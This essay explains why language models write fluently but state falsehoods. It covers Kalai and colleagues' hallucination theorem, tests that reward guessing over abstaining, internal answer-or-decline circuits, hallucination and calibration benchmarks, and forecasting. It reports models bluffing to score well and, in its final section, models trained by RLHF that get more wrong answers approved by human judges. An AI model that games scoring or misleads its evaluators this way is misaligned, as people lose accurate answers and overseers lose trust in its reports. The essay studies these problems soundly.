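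The result depends heavily on which statements you include. A reviewer of the paper suggested counting every possible statement, of which perhaps one in 1,000 is true. If a third of the true statements were fluent but only one in 1,000 of the false ones were, fluency would raise a statement's chance of being true from 0.1 percent to 25 percent. Fluency would then be very strong evidence, but a fluent statement would still probably be false.

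Reber and Unkelbach give three main reasons to expect fluent statements to be true in ordinary life. Speakers generally say what they believe. People also tend to repeat a true statement more than any one false alternative. For example, there is one correct figure for the present height of the Great Pyramid and any number of wrong ones, so people should come across the correct one most often. Finally, true statements fit together, and people find it easier to process ideas that fit together.

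### When the writer is a language model

A good chatbot is right about most everyday questions, so someone who believes its answers will do better than chance. That meets Reber and Unkelbach's standard, but the standard is low. A source that is right 70 percent of the time also meets it, yet few people would want to rely on such a source to choose a medicine. A high average also doesn't guarantee accuracy on a particular question. GPT-4 got the calculation for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit right but got a nearly identical, less common calculation wrong.

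Fluency is also weaker evidence of truth when the writer is a model. A person who writes a clear answer usually believes it, but a model writes clearly because of its training, which can reward convincing answers as well as correct ones. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models state invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts.

Repetition matters in training too, because a fact that appears in many documents becomes a likely continuation. But someone reading a single answer doesn't see those repetitions. If a chatbot says the Great Pyramid is 124 metres tall, the sentence reads as smoothly as it would with the correct figure, because the words around the number are what make it easy to read.

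Consistency is a better test, but a limited one, because an invented detail tends to fit the rest of a model's answer. GPT-4's wrong solution to the cipher, for example, was a coherent sentence. A reader who knows the subject may still notice that a false claim conflicts with other things they know. Reber and Unkelbach thought false statements might be less fluent for this reason, but knew of no evidence that they are. This wouldn't help people who ask a model because they don't know the subject.

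People could learn to treat fluency differently when they read a chatbot's answers. In Unkelbach's experiments they did so quickly, but the training used statements that were obviously true or false, and ease of processing was perfectly correlated with falsehood. Chatbot users often don't find out which answers were wrong. And if right and wrong answers are equally fluent, fluency can't help users tell them apart, so they would do better to ignore it, as people ignore Chernobyl's fame when they estimate its size.

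### How much a fluent answer should change your mind

To see what happens when wrong answers become as fluent as right ones, suppose a human expert and a language model each answer 1,000 questions, and each gets 700 right and 300 wrong.

The expert's writing is fluent in 90 percent of right answers but only 30 percent of wrong ones, perhaps because it is hard to explain something you don't understand. The model's writing is fluent in 99 percent of right answers and 97 percent of wrong ones.

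| | Fluent and right | Fluent and wrong | Chance that a fluent answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 630 | 90 | 87.5% |
| Language model | 693 | 291 | 70.4% |

The strength of fluency as evidence that an answer is right is the likelihood ratio, the share of right answers that are fluent divided by the share of wrong answers that are fluent. For the expert, it is 0.90/0.30, or 3. The odds that an answer is right start at 7 to 3, and multiplying them by 3 gives 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5 percent. For the model, the ratio is 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, so fluency hardly changes the odds.

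A reader who judges the model's fluent answers by the standard of human experts will expect 12.5 percent of them to be wrong, but 29.6 percent are. The reader may know how accurate the model is overall but still use the wrong likelihood ratio, overestimating how much more likely the model's correct answers are to be fluent than its incorrect ones.

By the same arithmetic, a fluent answer can deserve a great deal of trust. If the model were right on 95 percent of similar questions, and the likelihood ratio were the same, a fluent answer would have about a 95 percent chance of being right. Almost all of that trust would come from the model's record, and fluency would add about a tenth of a percentage point.

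### What polish can still reveal

A ratio of 1.02 is still more than 1, so fluency is slight evidence that an answer is right, and the real ratio for language models may be higher. In the invented example, the model writes only 16 clumsy answers, 7 right and 9 wrong, so a clumsy answer has about a 44 percent chance of being right, compared with 70 percent for its answers in general. A reader who notices that an answer contradicts itself or wanders off the subject therefore has good reason to doubt it, but this would alert the reader to only 9 of the model's 300 mistakes.

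Fluency is also more informative when readers don't know which system wrote a text. GPT-2's rambling answer about the president in 1880 was a fair sign that it was a weak model. Someone who knows they are using a current chatbot learns much less from another well-written paragraph, because nearly all its paragraphs are well written.

*Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) gives some evidence on whether polish and accuracy go together. Chen, Meng and colleagues collected 784 questions that 21 people with type 2 diabetes in China remembered asking AI systems. Seven specialists then scored four AI models' answers to a representative set of these questions, with separate scores for accuracy, clarity, safety, completeness and practical usefulness.

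The models were good at explaining facts and giving advice about daily life, but consistently worse at reasoning about medication and offering emotional support. Chen, Meng and colleagues repeatedly saw polished language give an answer more authority than its medical content deserved, which they call the "fluency illusion". A patient may therefore be better able to judge an answer's reliability by the subject of the question, such as diet or drug doses, than by how well the answer reads.

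Seven doctors' judgements about one disease are not enough to estimate a likelihood ratio for language models in general. To do that, researchers would need to collect many answers from one model to questions of similar difficulty, sort them by polish without knowing which were right, and count the mistakes in each group. They would also have to keep polish separate from hedging, because "I'm not certain" gives the reader information about uncertainty, however graceful the sentence is.

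## Why fluent models state falsehoods

Language models can write well about things they don't know, because good writing follows patterns and many facts don't. A model trained on enough text learns grammar thoroughly, but it can't use grammar to work out the birthday of someone mentioned only once, in an obituary. Developers could train the model to say "I don't know", but most tests of language models give that answer a zero, the same score as a wrong answer.

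Kalai, Nachum and colleagues set out this explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

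### Sorting valid statements from errors

All three of DeepSeek's answers were valid dates in the format the researchers had asked for. Dates appear throughout the training text, so a model learns what they look like. But a birthday can't be worked out from a person's name, so a model whose training text didn't include it can only guess.

Kalai and colleagues imagine a task of labelling statements as valid or not. Half the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Spelling errors like "Greatings. How kan eye help?" are easy to label because they break rules that a model can learn. But a statement that Colin Merivale was born on 29 August looks the same whether it is true or false.

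Any language model can do this sorting. You look up the probability the model gives to a statement, and label the statement valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem relates the mistakes in this sorting to the mistakes the model makes when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares how often statements above the cut-off appear in the model's output with how often they appear in the training text. When the model answers questions, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong answers to one question. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only about 0.005.

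The factor of two comes from the make-up of the pile. Suppose the sorting accepts a false statement. Half the pile is errors, all equally common, so this one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile. But the model gave it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will write it more than twice as often as it appears in the pile.

The sorting can also reject true statements. Suppose it rejects 10 percent of the training text, which is 5 percent of the pile. If δ is zero, 10 percent of what the model writes is also below the cut-off. Nearly all of that 10 percent must be false, because the true statements below the cut-off each have a probability of at most 1/|E| and are few compared with the errors.

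Training tends to keep δ small because, if the model wrote statements above the cut-off too rarely, raising their probabilities would lower the loss. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so they are all sorted as false. This is wrong only for the true date, but that date makes up half the pile, so the misclassification rate is 50 percent. By the theorem, the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

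A cleverer model wouldn't do better, because nothing in the training text depends on the missing date. As Kalai and colleagues point out in their proof, you can therefore treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. Whatever the model has learned, its sorting will be wrong half the time on average.

### When a fifth of birthdays appear once

How often a model has to guess depends on how many questions are about people missing from its training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate such a quantity by counting the examples that have appeared exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices are about people who appear only once, the next notice has roughly a 20 percent chance of being about somebody new.

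Kalai and colleagues use this estimate to prove a second bound. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. In full, the bound is:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once and *N* is the number of training examples. The bound holds with at least 99 percent probability. With 100 million examples and *s* at 20 percent, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, which leaves 18 percent before subtracting δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90 percentage points, so the bound is negative and uninformative.

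The unavoidable errors concern people whom the text doesn't mention at all. The people mentioned once are used only to estimate how many of these errors to expect. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen and guesses the rest. It would be wrong about 20 percent of the time, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be. They say later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

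The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that people ask about each person as often as the text does, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Real training text and questions don't meet these conditions, but Kalai and colleagues expect that to produce more errors. The proof also assumes that the facts follow no pattern. This suits birthdays better than facts like nationality, which a model can often guess from a name.

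The bound holds even if the training text includes many people saying "I don't know". A base model learns how often writers say this about a subject, which isn't the same as learning to say it when it lacks the answer itself.

### What this corrects in the autocomplete description

The theorem shows that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every document it had seen were true. Models also repeat mistakes from their training text. People who call language models autocomplete often attribute the falsehoods either to this copying or to writing one word at a time, which can leave a model with no true way to finish a sentence.

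The second explanation is that a model can produce an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on", after which a model that hasn't learned the date has no good way to continue. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that, statistically, this matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time. Their theorem concerns the probabilities of whole statements, so it would also apply to a system that produced each statement all at once. The *Nature* version presents the result as one about next-word training and compares that training to autocomplete, but the inequality in the theorem is the same. On this account, the falsehoods come from fitting a model to the distribution of text with limited evidence.

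The theorem also predicts where errors will be common. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data. They do worse on facts that appear only once, and on tasks their design doesn't suit. An old trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time.

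Newer models have a similar problem with counting letters because they read tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, reads DEEPSEEK as D/EEP/SEE/K. When the researchers asked it how many Ds are in the word, it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

References to books and articles fit the birthday pattern less well. Authors publicise their work, so most references should appear several times in the training data, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

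A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Prediction training doesn't produce such a program because it would be a very poor model of text. The preprint therefore concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy can never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer them.

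### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training doesn't have to make the model match the distribution of text, so the theorem no longer forces the model to guess. Post-training has reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues think it hasn't done more because developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing.

Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and zero for any other response. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model that always guesses when unsure will score higher on average than one that admits it doesn't know.

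The researchers examined ten tests from popular leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance can still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, and hardly ever declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost four times as many mistakes. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and got slightly more right than o4-mini, 21.8 percent against 20.2 percent.

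This is good evidence that common scoring methods favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods by these scores, and so end up with models that guess. This claim is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules to test it.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The remedy they propose is an old one from school exams, which is to take off points for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average:

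*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score is above zero, which happens when confidence *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, answering is better at any confidence above zero. The threshold rises to 50 percent with a penalty of 1, 75 percent with a penalty of 3, and 90 percent with a penalty of 9. At 60 percent confidence and a penalty of 3, for example, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points.

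Graders have penalized wrong answers before, often without saying so in the question. Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. The right amount of caution depends on the stakes, and a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models, using a simple method for reducing hallucinations. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it said "I don't know". The table shows each result without and then with this check. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

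| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score when the question states a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered GPT-5's rate of wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its rate of right answers by 7. Most users would probably accept that trade, but GPT-5 would drop on an ordinary leaderboard. The check improved every model's score when the question included the penalty. It also helped when the question specified no penalty, because the researchers then had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

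Telling the models about the penalty changed their behaviour even without the check. GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the researchers deducted a point for each mistake without telling it, and 0.18 when they told it. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

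The experiment shows which scoring rules would reward a method that reduces hallucinations, but it does not show whether new rules would lead developers to build more reliable models. People also seldom tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

### How a model comes to answer when it should decline

Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism by tracing calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active when a user asks a question, but features for a familiar person or thing suppress them. Haiku answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model fairly consistently said he played chess.

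The same failure can happen without interference. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one by other people. His name was familiar enough to switch off the default, but the model didn't have the fact it needed. This suggests that partly familiar subjects may be riskier than obscure ones.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and declining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model wrote its first token, they compared the score of the best token for starting an answer with that of the best token for starting a phrase such as "I don't know". The higher score predicted whether the model answered or declined in 97.6 percent of cases.

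Many of the test questions had no answer, for example because the researchers had removed a necessary document. The models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of these. The rate ranged from 11 percent for a Qwen model to 41 percent for a small Gemma model.

The researchers then found that about 5 percent of a typical network influences whether the model answers or declines. The parts that make answering more likely tend to be in earlier layers. Those that make declining more likely act mostly in the last fifth of the network, often too weakly to reverse the tendency to answer. Strengthening the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated needless refusals, but strengthening the declining parts even a thousandfold didn't eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

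The models nonetheless contained useful information about which questions they could answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the relevant parts of the models and decide whether they should answer. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the models' own tendencies, and cut needless refusals from 32 to 13 percent.

Haiku's default is to decline, and a signal of familiarity overrides it. In the open models, support for answering builds up first and a signal to decline arrives late. The two studies used different models, methods and kinds of question, so they may have found different mechanisms or parts of a similar one. Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to questions that have a right answer, such as when Kalai's birthday is. In both studies, though, a model could hallucinate despite having some internal signal to decline.

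### Hallucination rates in 2026

On hard factual questions, the best models of late 2026 range from rarely guessing to guessing most of the time. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test that the company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, covers business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11 percent.

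These hallucination rates are percentages of the questions a model didn't get right, not of all the questions. The test also gives a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59 percent of questions right and 5 percent wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68 percent, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22 percent wrong. When it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one anyway, for a hallucination rate of about 69 percent.

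Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the first version in November, the best models scored only slightly above zero, and the new version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. But a newer model doesn't always guess less. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

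Letting models search reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a set of 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 percent of cases without search and 30 percent with it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, search cut the rate from 53.8 to 38.2 percent. Both models date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

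Search was better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false claims about real ones. On the research questions, search reduced the share of Claude's references that failed a check from 38.6 to 7 percent, and the share of claims that the cited source didn't support from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. So even when a link works, a reader still has to open it to see whether the source supports the claim.

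Rates are much lower on everyday questions. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers 2025 models with access to the web, 4.5 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7 percent for the earlier o3. About one in 20 of GPT-5 Thinking's responses contained a major incorrect claim, compared with more than one in five of o3's. HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult, so neither its rates nor OpenAI's apply to language models in general.

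### Whether models are indifferent to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word for these falsehoods because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. They say a language model produces true and false sentences in the same way, and is designed to produce text that looks human rather than text that is accurate.

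Hicks and his co-authors take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who holds that a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which only requires a lack of concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether it has intentions.

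Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth fits base models well, since their training rewards matching the text whether or not it is true. Even the incentives in later training partly support the account, because they can reward guessing in the way an exam rewards a student who bluffs for marks, and that student is a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense.

One reply is that developers also train chatbots to be accurate, for example by rewarding correct answers to math problems. Grzankowski and colleagues' Play-Doh argument implies that this training can change what a system is for. Hicks and his co-authors could respond that rewarding correct answers without penalizing bluffs is a poor way to aim at truth.

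Another reply to the "bullshit" account is that internal signals about whether a model knows the answer affect what it writes, which they shouldn't if truth made no difference to its output. Such signals lead Haiku to decline a question about Michael Batkin, and GPT-5 and the other models on SimpleQA generally abstained more when mistakes were penalized more heavily. A defender of the account can fairly object to calling these signals a concern for truth, because familiarity isn't truth, as Haiku's mistake about Karpathy shows. The signals still make the answers more reliable than they would otherwise be.

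The two sides may also mean different things by indifference. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but people rely on it because its reading depends on the temperature. A model can also lack concern for truth and still get most capital cities right, though it gets few birthdays of obscure people right. Readers can take the word "bullshit" as a useful warning that a confident sentence doesn't express a belief somebody has checked, but they can't use it to tell which sentences are likely to be false.

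## Whether a model's doubt reaches its wording

If a model worded its shakier claims less confidently, readers could tell which ones to check. But "confidence" can mean three things. Internal confidence is the probability the network assigns to an answer. Stated confidence is the number a model produces when someone asks how sure it is. Tone is how certain the prose sounds, with or without words such as "probably".

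The probability a model assigns to an answer, the wording of that answer and the confidence it states when asked can all disagree. If someone asks for the year of a minor treaty, the network might give "1648" a probability of 0.55, the answer might read "The two sides signed it in 1648", and a follow-up question about certainty might produce "90 percent". The model generates the "90" token by token, as it does everything else, so nothing guarantees that it matches the 0.55.

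A model's internal probabilities can also mislead, especially if it reasons in writing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning. Its final line mostly repeats that answer, so the answer gets a high probability there even if the reasoning was weak.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, by comparing the two within groups of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 90 percent confidence and 50 with 60 percent confidence. In the first group, 35 answers are right, so accuracy is 70 percent and the gap is 20 points. In the second, 30 are right, so accuracy is 60 percent and there is no gap. The groups are the same size, so the average gap is 10 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error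 and write it as 0.10.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. The 65 right and 35 wrong answers in the example make 2,275 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 700 pairs and the two tie in 1,125, which gives a score of about 0.55.

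A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If a model answered 65 of 100 questions correctly and gave every answer 65 percent confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the number wouldn't help anyone find the 35 mistakes. If it instead gave every right answer 90 percent and every wrong one 80 percent, a user who noticed the pattern could find all the mistakes, although the average gap between confidence and accuracy would be 34.5 percentage points.

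Damani and colleagues found milder versions of both when they compared ways of measuring one model's confidence on the same questions. The average probability of the tokens in its final answer had an AUROC of 0.72 but a calibration error of 0.36. A probe that read the model's activations had a calibration error of 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55.

Poor calibration is easier to correct than confidence scores that don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Someone who knows that a model's "90 percent" answers are right 70 percent of the time can read "90 percent" as 70 percent, but adjusting the scores can't separate right and wrong answers that have the same score.

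The Brier score combines both qualities. For each answer, you take the confidence as a number between 0 and 1, subtract 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. The model in the example scores 0.245. If it had given 70 percent instead of 90, it would have scored 0.225.

### What earlier models could report

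Language models have had some ability to judge their own answers for years. The Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the format was suitable. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, and the results were encouraging.

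They also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one. The predicted probability rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. Damani and colleagues cite several studies in which other models became overconfident after training with rewards. Training on checkable problems usually rewards a lucky guess as much as an answer the model could be sure of. This creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in tests.

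### Stated confidence in 2025 and 2026

The best recent models can give useful probabilities for their answers, but other models from the same companies may not. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, each with four options, and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions required arithmetic or picturing a physical scene. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, or for something almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

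Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Picking options at random and giving each a confidence of 25 percent would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its confidence figures were close to 25 percent or above 80, and it was severely overconfident about physical scenes and words in books.

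Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 scored 0.141 when set to reason briefly, 0.117 at its standard setting, and 0.121 at its high setting.

According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, accuracy and calibration differ, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wasn't the best calibrated. That is weak evidence, since it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places and the Brier score partly measures accuracy. The models that did worse than random guessing despite reasonable accuracy are better evidence. A good score doesn't mean perfect calibration, because Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

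Newer models also differ in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, quizzed several models on charts and tables, with 102 answers per model. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.9 percent confidence and got 97.1 percent right. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8 percent confidence but got only 84.3 percent right. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but averaged 89.3 percent confidence. A user would therefore need to know a model's record to interpret a stated confidence of 98 percent.

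These averages also don't measure discrimination, which seems to have been poor in a harder test. Sánchez had six models answer 41 questions about invented financial documents. They got between 83 and 89 percent right with only the relevant files available. Their scores fell to between 68 and 81 percent when he added irrelevant files, and were between 38 and 71 percent on questions that required five linked look-ups. Yet Sánchez reports that a model's stated confidence was the same whether it was right or wrong. The test is small, and he found that several of his conclusions depended on how the grading program treated the answers.

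### Rewarding accurate doubt

Developers can train a model to give better numbers by making the reward depend on them. Damani and colleagues had a model write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, then subtracted the answer's Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With full confidence, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. A wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

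If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the average reward is *p*<sup>2</sup> − (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating confidence lowers the average reward. For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while a stated confidence of 1 gives 0.40.

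A model could instead avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, but that earns 0. An honest confidence earns *p*<sup>2</sup>, which is more if the answer has any chance of being right, so the answer most likely to be right still earns the most. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that it wouldn't hold for every scoring rule. With the logarithmic rule, for example, an honest 50 percent would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, so the model would score higher by giving a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

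The researchers tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to doubt. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | Right answers, similar questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Right answers, other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
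|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On similar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. After training with the usual reward, the stated confidence gave no indication of whether an answer was right.

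The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. A calibration error of 0.21 is twice the error in the example of 100 answers, and an AUROC of 0.68 means that in many pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer still had the higher confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

This training targets the confidence figure that the model writes after its answer. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer itself includes a word like "probably", so a model could learn to give an accurate confidence figure of 40 percent and still write the answer in a tone of complete certainty.

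### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of stated confidence because nobody can look up the answer and forecasters submit only a probability. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes tournaments in which developers enter AI systems, called bots, to compete for a share of $175,000 in prizes a year. Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. One earlier question was what the average price of petrol in the United States would be in April 2026.

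The score compares the probabilities that two sides assigned to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 60 percent and the bots gave it 49 percent, the bots are about 20 points behind.

That was roughly the average gap in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is about the difference between 60 percent and 59.8 percent. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 percent of the time.

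The near tie doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, because results vary widely from question to question. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. The near tie depends on selecting good bots, since a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

A rival test has a similar result, but its human forecasts are older. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is reasonable. The objection doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, in which people and bots forecast the same new events.

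Systems built on language models can therefore make probability judgements about as well as skilled people, though with a lot of help. Metaculus's own bots, for example, search the news, forecast each question five times and combine the results. Someone who asks a chatbot whether petrol prices will rise usually gets a few paragraphs of prose, and nobody later scores how confident the answer sounded against what prices did.

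### Training for approval

Post-training on people's ratings can make a model's tone a less reliable guide to whether its answers are true, because raters see only the text. If a firmer style raises approval from 50 to 60 percent for right and wrong answers alike, training will favour that style even though it makes no answer more accurate.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens under ordinary training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for training on ratings. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

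For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward that imitated people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and another with a reward that imitated judgements of arguments about similar passages. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

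The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
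| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

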